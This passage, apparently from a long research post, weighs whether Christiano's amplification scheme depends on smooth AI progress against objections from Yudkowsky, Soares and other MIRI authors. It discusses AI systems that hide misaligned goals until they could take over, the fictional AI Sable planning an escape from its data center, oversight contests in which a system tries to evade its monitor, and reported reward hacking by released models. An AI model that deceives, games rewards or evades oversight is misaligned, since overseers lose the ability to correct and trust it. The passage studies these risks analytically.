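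A score on a fixed test can look far more abrupt. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 percent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version that month.

This also tests capability continuity, but it can't distinguish a jump from a steady rise. The odds of solving a problem went from 5:95 to 97.6:2.4 in 14 months, an increase of about 770 times. If the odds grew by the same factor every month, that factor was about 1.6, and the score would have gone from 20 to 80 percent in only six months. People who looked at the test only at the start and end would see AI go from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them, even though the underlying trend had no break.

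*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) measured how well OpenAI's agents do AI research, the work that matters most for takeoff. In October the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Christiano had predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually, passing through intermediate levels like these. The success rate was uneven, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code that serves models. Such unevenness complicates amplification, because a new model could be only slightly better than its overseer on average but far better at a particular skill.

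Whether this automation speeds up AI progress is a separate question from capability and impact. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

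A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). By contrast, the October figures suggest that the feedback was still weak. Christiano would expect it to strengthen gradually, while Yudkowsky's comparison with the nuclear pile implies that it could stay weak until just before it ran away.

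The best evidence on impact continuity is in the national accounts. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, linked the upward revision to that figure partly to business investment in AI. Even 4.3 percent is far below the roughly 19 percent a year that would double output in four years. Spending on building data centers also counts as output before the AI inside them has produced anything. Productivity is a better guide to what AI contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that output per hour was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

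Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the end, and so far it has. This is also consistent with Christiano's forecast, because he expected the large effects to come later. But in 2021 Christiano said that one of the signs that would make him suspect Yudkowsky was right was AI that looks really smart while adding little value. AI can now help prove the Riemann hypothesis while productivity grows at 2.1 percent, which fits that description fairly well, although the surge of investment Christiano predicted has also arrived.

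## Which of the 2018 objections survive if progress is smooth

In 2018, Yudkowsky guessed that he and Christiano disagreed on two critical points. One was how much chaos developers would go through before anything like gradient descent faithfully learned what they wanted. The other was whether corrigibility has a simple core that developers could find by looking for ways of thinking that seem corrigible over a short range of ability. Neither point is about takeoff speed, and the two sources of disagreement that Christiano named in reply aren't either.

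This doesn't settle the matter, because people can be wrong about why they disagree. By 2022, both sides had language models to examine, and Christiano and Soares revisited the 2018 objections.

### The exchange of 2022

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger defended MIRI's early work. They conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go, but Soares complained that critics declared MIRI's predictions wrong without asking what they were. He too had expected GPT-3 to answer simple word problems in ways people would call ethical, and he had never thought that was the hard part of alignment.

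Christiano partly agreed. He was frustrated when people saw a system do what everybody expected and then became optimistic about the kind of system that had always worried researchers. But he thought Yudkowsky had made some wrong predictions. In 2018 Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people so well that the imitation would be smart and good, and would stay good inside a Chinese Room Bureaucracy.

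Christiano thought language models made this view look much worse. He expected inexact imitations to do useful work and to share people's common sense about what one ought to do. He thought they would probably keep these qualities when many of them worked together, though this was not clear to him. He found it plausible that all this would happen well before any AI was powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some goal of its own. He agreed that the X-and-only-X problem would be a giant concern after that point.

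Christiano's other example was an old argument by Yudkowsky about two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. An AI that describes the effects of each plan has to know that the music matters. Christiano thought GPT-3 already understood enough about what people care about to do this. Soares agreed, but he thought the story was about how hard it is to specify what you want.

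Soares did not yet think the 2018 view looked much worse. Christiano asked him which of the three qualities would be hard to get before AI became smart enough to be dangerous.

Soares answered that some tasks require dangerous abilities, whether or not we call them intelligence. For example, even a very good image classifier can be unable to pick out a screenshot of the code for a friendly AI. He also thought that a weak AI's good behavior is little evidence of how its stronger successors will behave. Apes have children, for example, but their more intelligent descendants, humans, did not make it their goal to spread their genes.

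On staying good in a bureaucracy, he guessed that the real disagreement was over whether a group of "non-scary reasoners" could divide up hard thinking, such as having insights about a mathematical problem, without the group itself becoming scary. He doubted that it could, and thought nobody had seen much evidence either way. Christiano had told Yudkowsky nearly the same thing four years earlier, saying that they disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed.

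Christiano replied that, as far as he could tell, nothing would contradict Soares's view "until the end of days". Suppose Soares predicts that powerful AI will make plans whose consequences it can't explain. Existing language models can mostly explain their plans as far as they understand them, which should be evidence against his prediction unless he was already confident that these models would be able to. He could cite AlphaZero in his favor, since it plans well and explains nothing, but he would then have to predict that developers could not easily train such a system to explain itself.

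Soares accepted that people who predicted each next small step deserved a little more credit than he did each day, though he did not think the difference was large. They gained this credit because he had spread his expectations over a wider range of outcomes. For all he knew, language models might stop improving the next day.

Gradual progress matters to the argument between Christiano and Soares. Christiano saw a continuous path from today's models to dangerous ones, so he treated each step along it as evidence about the dangerous models. Soares did not think the skills he cared about were on that path.

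### Automated programming since 2022

Soares did not think language models could reach fully automatic programming or engineering. He would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could program "complex projects like twitter" by themselves. He also doubted that an AI could repair a large, faulty codebase, where the fix depends on some subtle behavior of the whole system, before it was close to doing a programmer's core thinking.

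AI has since mostly reached the first of these. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AIs often complete very large software tasks if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. In August, Willison (2026) quoted the software entrepreneur Paul Dix describing how AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months. The program now runs on millions of developers' machines. The AI was translating an existing program into another programming language, so it could always compare its version with the original.

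So Soares's prediction looks wrong for programming that a machine can check. It is still open for engineering outside software, and for work where somebody has to decide what to build and no easy test exists.

It is harder to say whether the improvement was smooth. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who denied that the change had been gradual and said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". But Redwood Research estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in the two and a half months between the releases of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That might be enough to turn an agent that usually fails at a long job into one that usually finishes it.

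Progress was faster than some careful forecasts predicted. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* recounts a median forecast that AI would handle 24-hour software tasks by the end of 2026. Early that year, Opus 4.6 already had an estimated limit of about 12 hours. The author did not take the exact number literally, because such estimates rest on only a few very long tasks.

These results support Christiano's view that inexact imitations can be useful before they are dangerous. The support is weaker than it looks because developers also train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, and a model that learns to pass tests is no longer only imitating people. The results also provide little evidence about Soares's non-scary reasoners, since one strong model working for hours is different from many weak ones dividing up a problem.

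### Two tests

We can find out which objections depend on a jump by changing one assumption at a time. In the first case, capability continuity holds perfectly, so every new model is only slightly more capable than the last. In the second, everything in Christiano's scheme works as long as the steps are small, but one new model is far more capable than its overseer.

| Objection from 2018 | If progress is perfectly smooth | If small steps are safe but one model jumps ahead |
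|---|---|---|
| Aligned parts need not make an aligned whole | Stands | The group stays safe but can't judge the new model |
| Imitations are too inexact to trust | Stands, though language models have weakened it | An exact imitation would stay safe, but an inexact one might not |
| Training leaves squiggles | Stands, but developers get more chances at repair | A single failure could be too large to repair |
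| Corrigibility is hard to learn | Stands | The AI stays corrigible only if corrigibility has a core that carries over |
| The first useful learner is already dangerous | Stands if danger comes before usefulness | AI could skip the stage of being useful but harmless |
| Safety takes too long or costs too much | Depends on how fast AI improves and how close rivals are | Much of the extra research has to happen after the jump |

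None of the objections depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. Christiano's supporters and opponents can both accept that a jump is a separate way for the scheme to fail. *takes on takeoff* likewise says that methods in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter ones depend on there being no big jump in ability.

Smooth progress affects the composition objection least. Even if AI improved by only 1 percent a month, Yudkowsky's one-day workers would run out of time before they learned calculus. Gradual improvement helps only if people can also divide an idea like calculus into small pieces.

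Smooth progress helps more with squiggles. Christiano's retraining works only on failures that developers survive, and if models gain power slowly, developers will probably see many harmless failures before a catastrophic one.

Smooth progress also helps with corrigibility, but only if developers can renew corrigibility each round, as Christiano intends. When ability grows in small steps, every test could go well even if corrigibility has no core that lasts over a large increase in ability.

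### A dangerous imitator without a jump

MIRI's worry about imitation also took a new form that doesn't require a sudden jump. Soares discussed this version in late 2022 with Holden Karnofsky, who was writing a series of essays on AI risk. Karnofsky described their conversation in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed.

They imagined a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3. They assumed that learning to predict text would enable it to do the work of a top alignment researcher. Its developers would then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to train it on one task, acting exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. Karnofsky chose this setup because it seemed unusually safe to him. Both men agreed that a completely faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

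Soares expected the model to become dangerous anyway. It can predict Alice's routine work from simple habits, such as moving on to another neuron when she finishes examining one, but these habits don't help it predict what she will do when she reaches a problem nobody has seen before. For that, it has to learn what makes her effective, which includes gaining knowledge, keeping options open, removing obstacles and reconsidering her own goals. These patterns appear throughout human writing and are useful for almost any goal.

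Alice's unwillingness to do terrible things is harder to learn. Ordinary text contains few situations in which a good person would act differently from a patient bad one. Even someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world would not murder strangers for their money, because it would be a bad plan. So Soares thought the model would learn to pursue power and options well before it learned Alice's values reliably. On problems beyond its training, the model would learn from its failures how to get things done, but nothing would correct its mistakes about what is right.

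Soares was about 85 percent confident of this, while Karnofsky considered it possible but much less likely. No experiment supports the argument directly, and it assumes that a model could learn to do groundbreaking research mainly by predicting text. But it doesn't require a jump, because the model could gain one set of habits before the other during a smooth training run.

Karnofsky listed this as one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky. The other was the "sharp left turn", which does depend on something like a jump. Soares used the phrase in 2022 for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalize much further but its alignment does not. That objection would lose most of its force if progress were smooth, but Yudkowsky did not make it in 2018.

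### Whether the chain can start

Yudkowsky objects that the induction cannot begin from a weak system, because the base case needs a dangerous learner. Developers can start safely only if AI becomes useful for amplification at a lower level of ability than the one at which unaligned AI becomes dangerous. Smooth progress guarantees that AI will pass through every level, but not that the useful level comes first.

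In 2018 Yudkowsky thought d would come before u, or very close to it, even for an AI that only imitated people with an IQ of 90. He seems to have been wrong about splitting up questions and writing large programs, since models now do both and have not seized control of anything. For the kind of research in Karnofsky's example, Soares still thinks d comes first, and nobody has shown otherwise.

A jump would matter here too. Even if the level of ability at which AI becomes useful (u) is lower than the level at which it becomes dangerous (d), a new method could take AI from below u to above d in one step. Developers would then have no model that was both useful and safe to start with.

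### Continuity in a wider sense

*Continuity Assumptions* argues against treating these objections as independent of continuity, on the grounds that intuitions about continuity lie behind most disagreements about AI safety, including many that have nothing to do with takeoff speed. One of its examples is whether some AIs will try to deceive people and do it badly before any can do it well. If so, developers could give each model tasks that tempt it to deceive, observe its failed attempts, and use what they learn on the next model.

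In the comments, the author added that amplification makes much more sense if progress is continuous, because good oversight would detect a steep rise in abilities and slow the process down. If progress is discontinuous, the author wrote, developers "just jump off the cliff at some unknown step". The author guessed that most disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky partly involve this question of continuity.

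A commenter replied that progress could be smooth but still too fast to help. In the example, somebody invents a learning algorithm that goes from knowing nothing to the level of a preschooler in 24 hours, and from there to superintelligence in the next 24. The author thought developers with sensible oversight could still stop in between. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level.

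Soares made a related point in 2018, when he said nobody claimed that AlphaZero's learning curve had massive breaks. He thought the key question was whether early general AI would improve because existing systems moved further along their learning curves or because new systems started on much steeper ones. In the second case, a new model could far surpass an overseer built from an older one even though both had improved smoothly.

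The essay is right that Christiano's answers on squiggles and corrigibility depend on failures appearing in a mild form first. But smooth growth in ability does not guarantee that misbehavior will develop gradually. The essay's argument also does not apply to the composition objection, because whether short-lived workers can share an understanding of calculus does not depend on whether progress is smooth or sudden.

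### What delay costs

Takeoff speed matters directly to one objection. Yudkowsky thought the extra problems a careful team has to solve would plausibly add two years to development, while a careless team could train on any score that worked. As he understood it, Christiano's plan allowed about six months of extra work to make amplification stable. He did not expect such a complicated recursive method to work in that time, even on the tenth attempt, and he worried that one of the first nine failures would kill everybody.

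Whether two years is a long time depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best AI doubles every six months. A team that falls two years behind faces rivals with 16 times as much. If it doubles every month, two years contain 24 doublings, and the rivals have almost 17 million times as much.

A fast takeoff makes each month spent on research set a careful team back much further, but it shortens the delay caused by a fixed overhead in computation. The 20-fold slowdown that Yudkowsky could accept is about 4.3 doublings, which would put the team 26 months behind if power doubles every six months, but only a little over four months behind if it doubles every month. For the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered almost hopeless, the delays are 20 months and just over three months.

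Smooth progress has a drawback. If many companies are improving AI in small steps, as Christiano expects, the leader is never far ahead and can't accept safety measures that make its AI much less competitive. A project that had made a sudden breakthrough might have more time to spend on safety. This may be part of why Christiano is stricter than Yudkowsky about keeping safe AI competitive.

In December 2022 Christiano told Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture that he expected 5 to 50 percent of AI investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he thought concern about them would delay AI by three to six months. In his typical bad case the delay would be one to two years, and he thought a longer one would be hard for institutional and political reasons. Alfour expected only 1 to 5 percent of investment to go to alignment.

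By Christiano's estimates, developers might well wait six months for amplification to work, but the two years that Yudkowsky thought alignment would add are at the limit of what they would accept.

### What small steps buy

Smaller increases in capability are each safer, but more of them are needed to reach the same level. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these risks.

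Suppose ten steps lead from a weak AI to a very powerful one. Each step has a 5 percent chance of losing alignment, and nobody can restore it afterward. The chance that alignment survives all ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Now suppose developers cover the same distance in 100 steps, each a tenth of the size.

| How risk changes when steps are ten times smaller | Risk per step | Chance that alignment lasts for 100 steps |
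|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 5% | 0.6% |
| It falls in proportion to step size | 0.5% | 61% |
| It falls with the square of step size | 0.05% | 95% |

Smooth progress helps only if making each step smaller reduces its risk more than proportionally. If the risk per step falls in proportion to step size, the extra steps cancel almost all of the benefit. If it does not fall at all, taking many small steps makes the total risk much higher.

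Christiano's scheme trains a new model in every round, and if any training run can produce an inner optimizer, some of the risk in each round may stay the same however little the model improves. If less new ability meant fewer new flaws but the overseer always missed the same share of them, risk would fall in proportion to the size of the improvement. For risk to fall with the square of the improvement, the overseer must also miss a smaller share as the gap between it and the model narrows. If the number of new flaws and the share missed both shrink tenfold, the risk shrinks a hundredfold. So Christiano needs oversight that gets better as the steps get smaller.

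The calculation also assumes that each step can fail independently. If there is a 5 percent chance that the whole method is unsound, and otherwise it always works, the chance of success is 95 percent for any number of steps. The composition objection, that the method can't work for some kinds of thinking, is closer to this second case.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain of this kind. It models each step as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to escape oversight, and gives both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. A player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. The overseers have to win at every step, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

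They found that more steps help if the overseer has the advantage over a system of equal general ability. If the system has the advantage, a single large step appears best.

Their formula also shows that making the steps ever smaller eventually lowers the chance of success, even when the contest favors the overseer. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, both sides improve at the contest at the same rate as their general ability, and the target system is 800 points above the first overseer. One step succeeds 9 percent of the time, four steps succeed 33 percent of the time, and a hundred steps succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. However small the gap at each step, the overseer still has at least about a 9 percent chance of losing, and a hundred steps repeat that risk a hundred times.

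Engels and colleagues also had language models play four such contests against each other. They estimated how often oversight would succeed, with the best number of steps, for a system 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates were 9.4 percent for a role-played escape from a laboratory, 10 percent for finding hidden flaws in code, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, and 51.7 percent for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

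These are poor estimates of how well amplification would work. The models deceived only because the researchers told them to, and the researchers tested single steps and then calculated the combined result. Each step also depended on one contest, whereas the repeated checks that Christiano wants could reduce the risk per step to far below 9 percent, unless the overseer has a blind spot.

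## Whether the first AI able to take over is a discontinuity of its own

Even if every step in Christiano's amplification chain is small, one of them produces the first AI that could take over. Developers can repair any failure they notice before that step, but they may never get the chance afterward. MIRI argues that gradual progress is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds. Critics answer that this argument depends on an unstated assumption that ability jumps suddenly.

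### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in 2022. He said he would accept an AI powerful enough to stop everybody else from building a deadly one, provided it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he argued that developers must achieve this on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that would kill everybody if it were misaligned. He thought people would work out how to align AI within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

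An AI reaches the critical level when it could, for example, get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. Developers can't let it try this and then correct it, so they have to train it while it would be harmless even if misaligned, and hope the training still holds at the critical level.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to doubt that it would hold. A more capable AI has options that a weaker one lacks, and killing its programmers becomes a real option only once the AI is confident it would win. Developers could simulate that choice for a weaker model and train away the bad response, but he expected this to produce local patches that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

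He also argued from the order in which problems appear. One problem is that an AI may change its behavior to look more aligned than it is. If we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem appears about halfway through the series, so half of the problems would appear only after AIs had begun to hide them. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on the real problems.

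Neither of these reasons requires a jump in ability. Yudkowsky added one that does, arguing that fast gains were likely and would break many safeguards at about the same time.

Yudkowsky made a similar case by telling Shlegeris a story about a dragon, in which everything happens gradually. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a 2025 post that collects several critics' complaints, quotes Shlegeris's account. He understood Yudkowsky to be saying that even arbitrarily gradual progress leads to huge problems, because there is "a crucial phase change" between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can. According to the post, the story makes the same assumption that the critics had been questioning.

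*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the argument with an invented AI called Sable. Its makers controlled earlier models with what the book calls clever tricks. They run Sable overnight for sixteen hours, using a new method that lets a model do far more thinking in parallel. During the run, Sable finds a way around its training and makes a plan to escape from its data center.

### Collier and Harms on whether the book needs a jump

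Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. The first version of her review described an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, as "load-bearing for everything that follows". She argued that developers will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. She thought the book's claim that they get only one depended on a hidden premise, that existing AIs differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing.

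Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that Sable can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. The book's authors chose this to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion. He also denied that having only one shot makes earlier work useless. If astronomers found a killer asteroid too late for a second attempt at deflecting it, people would still have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge. They would have only one shot because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible.

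Harms imagined Yudkowsky saying of current alignment research, "It's not that the work is irrelevant, it's that it's insufficient." He agreed that a long period with weaker AIs would help. But an AI that tries to take over and fails gives developers experience with a related and probably easier problem, not with AIs that could succeed.

Collier replied in the comments that she had considered distinguishing between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and other kinds of discontinuity, but had used the most extreme wording, which she agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first general AI and the systems before it. Her published review, *More Was Possible* (2025), now refers to fast takeoff and notes that Yudkowsky denies depending on it. It argues that without some radical discontinuity, it is very hard to believe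 either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

She therefore objects largely to the book's confidence. She said she would agree with a book arguing that the chance of everybody dying is unacceptably high. Harms conceded that the book does not show that death is certain, because nobody can know how good alignment research will be when somebody first builds a superintelligence. After these concessions, they did not disagree very much.

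They disagreed more about what an AI would need to take over the world. Collier doubted that there is a level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to do it. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in takeover scenarios would need many slow experiments. She expected a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but cannot take over alone, and thought the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded. If she is right, the level of ability needed for takeover is not fixed, and good defenses can raise it.

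Christiano had made a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought that by the time one AI could build the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's stories, other AIs would already have either killed people by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human technology. But even if this raised the threshold of ability needed for a takeover, there would still be a threshold. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs that all wait for the right time to act, in which case the other AIs would not protect people.

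### How abrupt is Sable?

The comments on Harms's essay include a long argument about whether the Sable story contains a jump. Collier said that Sable learns to edit itself during training, which no earlier model in the book could do, and develops a way of encoding its thoughts that its makers can't read. A defender of the book replied that the engineers had already built Sable to reason in something other than human language, and that earlier models had also thought about avoiding retraining. On this view, Sable was merely the first to make a plan that worked, and some model has to be first even if ability grows continuously.

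The defender added that real training runs are just as uneven. OpenAI's early reasoning models combined tool use, heavy training on problems with checkable answers, and large amounts of AI-generated data. Someone could describe these as three breakthroughs in one generation, much like the advances behind Sable.

Shlegeris thought the engineers in the story would probably have increased the parallel thinking gradually, if only for practical reasons. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he added that this probably would not have saved a company as careless as he expects real ones to be. He seems right about Sable. The story includes a fairly large step, but a slower version could end the same way, so the argument does not depend on that step.

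### Three claims about the threshold

The people in this dispute often misunderstand each other because they use "discontinuity" for three different claims about the point when an AI first becomes able to take over. The first is that the stakes rise suddenly. The second is that the AI's behavior changes suddenly because its incentives do. The third is that what developers learned from weaker systems stops being informative.

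Harms's asteroid example is about the stakes. Christiano accepts the point, and his inductive argument doesn't contradict it. If a step has a 95 percent chance of preserving alignment when failure would be harmless, raising the stakes removes the chance to try again but doesn't change that figure.

In the earlier example of a chain of 100 steps with a 5 percent risk at each, alignment survives about 0.6 percent of the time if nobody can repair anything. If the AI can't take over until after step 90, and developers notice and fix every earlier failure, only the last ten steps count and the figure rises to about 60 percent. A threshold late in the chain therefore helps developers a lot, but only with the failures they notice, and whether they notice a failure depends partly on the AI's incentives.

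An AI that is too weak to take over has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, as in Yudkowsky's 2021 example of an AI that waits until it can hide everything. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI likewise expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* wrote that earlier models may have been scheming for a long time, and that developers would get the first real test of their alignment work when they ran a model that could take over.

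In that case, alignment failed at an earlier step and nobody noticed. The model that takes over has the same goals as its predecessors but a better opportunity to act on them. Christiano's induction already faces the problem of an overseer with a blind spot, and here the overseer had many rounds in which to find the flaw.

Harms also suggested that weaker AIs might not think about takeover at all, because such thoughts would not get them anything they want, and that the first dangerous AI might also be the first to invest heavily in scheming. He said this was hard to judge and that his argument did not depend on it. If it did happen, the overseer would have no earlier plot to find and would have to recognize a new kind of thought in the round when it first appears.

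Christiano agreed in 2022 that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, and that above some level of ability an AI with almost any goal would behave well in training to keep its influence. He did not think AIs could hide how capable they are, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, and that training removes the ones that hold back. This is a good argument against hidden ability, but such training would not remove an AI that does impressive work while hiding its goals.

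Neither of these claims defeats the induction by itself. Higher stakes don't stop an overseer from keeping harmful optimization out of the next model. A change in incentives doesn't either, as long as the overseer can still recognize a plan before the model acts on it. But if nothing developers learned below the threshold applies above it, the inductive step fails at the threshold, and a single failed step defeats the induction.

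### Whether failures below the threshold teach anything

In 2022, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often switched between saying that developers must succeed on the first critical try and saying that they can't learn anything about alignment from failures beforehand. He agreed with the first claim but rejected the second, arguing that researchers already had small models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for understanding an AI's internals that they could not yet meet.

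He did see a serious difference from ordinary engineering. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they will not have to solve it until it is too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

In *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defense of the book, the blogger Raemon grants that something like this complaint is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky. But he argues that it does not affect the book's thesis, which is about AI built with anything close to present understanding. The thesis would still be true if people survived because they learned enough along the way. On this reading, though, the book leaves open whether a scheme like Christiano's could work, since the scheme is meant to produce that kind of learning.

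Shlegeris thought the book could not leave that open. It argues that superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone, and then concludes that superintelligence will kill everyone. That conclusion requires the further claim that no change in the world before somebody builds it will affect the outcome. Researchers by then may have decades more experience and very capable AIs to help them. Shlegeris used to argue for the same conclusion by assuming that weaker AIs would have little effect on the world, but he stopped when he changed his mind about takeoff speeds.

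He also accused his opponents of switching between claiming that something will happen and claiming that it would happen even if AI improved gradually. He wanted to discuss the dragon story only in the gradual case. He said that what matters in that case is whether researchers would have seen the strange behavior in weaker models if they had looked harder. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that some crucial phenomena would not have been visible in those models.

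The computer scientist Boaz Barak read the book as assuming a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. He cited its description of "the gap between before and after" as the central difficulty. But that description fits a threshold in stakes equally well. Barak's reading is correct only if the authors also think the AIs on either side of the gap are very different, and Harms says their argument doesn't require this.

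William MacAskill, a philosopher, thought the book skipped the most important period, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He would replace the question of whether people can align a superintelligence with a series of questions:

1. Can people align or control an AI slightly below human level?
2. Can people and that AI align or control a human-level one?
3. Can people and both of those AIs align or control one slightly above human level?

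This is very close to Christiano's chain, except that MacAskill also wants the AIs to do a lot of alignment research. He did not think progress had to be slow. Going from AI that automates AI research to true superintelligence might take only months, which is still much slower than the days or seconds Yudkowsky once considered.

Whether months would be enough is uncertain. A commenter on *The title is reasonable* imagined AI speeding up safety research by a factor of 2.5 for one year and 4 for the next, after which AIs could do all of the research. Those two years would produce about six and a half years' worth of unaided work. But the commenter had begun to think that even well-aligned AIs might struggle to improve alignment methods as fast as AI ability grew, if a company gave that work only 5 percent of its resources. In that case the lessons from each generation of AI would still be valid,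 but the next generation would arrive before anyone had finished learning them.

### What could make the lessons fail without a jump

Yudkowsky's argument about deception is one reason weaker models might teach developers too little. If AIs learn to hide problems halfway through the series, developers never see the problems that come later. Christiano replied that developers can study deception in advance. Failing to solve it would kill them, but solving it would let them see the remaining problems and work on those. So the order of the problems makes solving deception very important, but it does not make the rest unsolvable.

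A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* gave a better reason. If an earnest model gradually develops a sense of humor and begins to use sarcasm, a humorless overseer that reads its thoughts may not notice that some of the same words now mean the opposite. An update could therefore break oversight without making the model more capable, just by changing how its concepts relate to each other.

This would damage Christiano's scheme more than the argument from stakes does, because it could happen in any round, without a sudden jump in ability. Christiano replies that each overseer contains copies of the latest model, which would share most of its concepts, including any sense of humor it had already developed. Developers would still have to catch each change in the round when it happened. They could also try to keep models thinking in plain human language, though another commenter expected this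 to make them far less capable.

A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* raises a different worry, that it would be hard to convince an AI that it could take over when it couldn't, so developers can't learn what it would do by staging the opportunity. This problem limits tests of behavior but applies much less to inspecting a model's internals, which is one reason Christiano's scheme relies on informed oversight instead of behavior alone.

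Another commenter there compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket. A seal either holds the gas in or lets it out, so a small change in temperature had an enormous effect. The comparison shows that gradual causes can have sudden results, but the earlier launches had still provided evidence of the danger. Engineers had found damaged seals after several of them and had warned against launching in the cold. Their managers launched anyway, which is closer to the institutional failure that Christiano fears.

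Yudkowsky's claim that a more intelligent AI operates under drastically different conditions from a less intelligent one is also weaker if training never stops. Christiano saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require developers to train a system at a low level of intelligence and then rely on it at a much higher one. They could keep training it as its intelligence gradually rose. He found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than those about takeoff speed. Continued training still can't include a real takeover attempt, so it reduces the difference between training and use but doesn't eliminate it.

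Together, these reasons make a fair case that some evidence from weaker AIs will mislead developers, and that they will not know in advance which part. None of the reasons shows that such evidence is worthless. One of the book's defenders thought a gradual approach would probably work if developers treated it as seriously as engineers treat space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, but complained that people mostly used gradual progress as an excuse not to face those challenges.

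### What developers have learned from failures so far

Commenters on *Contra Collier on IABIED* disagreed about what to conclude from the record of misbehavior that developers have already had to correct in models too weak to take over. The book's defender saw a long series of surprises in which AIs got around trusted safeguards, and no reason to expect the next safeguard to hold. Collier couldn't think of many failures that had been too technically difficult to fix. Judging by the record alone, she saw a good case that people would instead fail through laziness or the pursuit of power.

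Another commenter answered with the example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Companies knew that models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this, but could not fix it before releasing them. Anthropic did not necessarily know what caused some other unwanted behavior in Claude Opus 4, so it could only apply patches that might not keep working. The commenter did not think any of this showed that alignment was extremely hard.

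These failures showed developers a problem while people could still correct it. But Christiano's induction depends on an overseer finding harmful optimization in each new model, and a patch that nobody fully understands is poor evidence that the overseer has found it. The releases also fit his prediction that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment first.

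## Experiments on splitting hard problems among limited workers

In 2018 Christiano wanted experiments to settle whether limited workers can split up hard thinking, and in 2022 Soares thought there was little evidence either way. Researchers have run a fair number of tests, first on toy problems and with people, and more recently with large teams of AI agents. Many show that a group can follow a plan through small steps. Yudkowsky asked for something harder, since the one-day workers in his example have to invent Hessian-free optimization without being told how.

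So it matters who divided the problem in each experiment and whether anyone understood the whole problem. It also matters whether one worker with more time could have done the same job, because amplification is supposed to produce systems more capable than their members.

### Puzzles that a program can divide

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a neural network on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the network was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. In another, it had to find the shortest route between two points on a map with 64 points and 128 one-way links.

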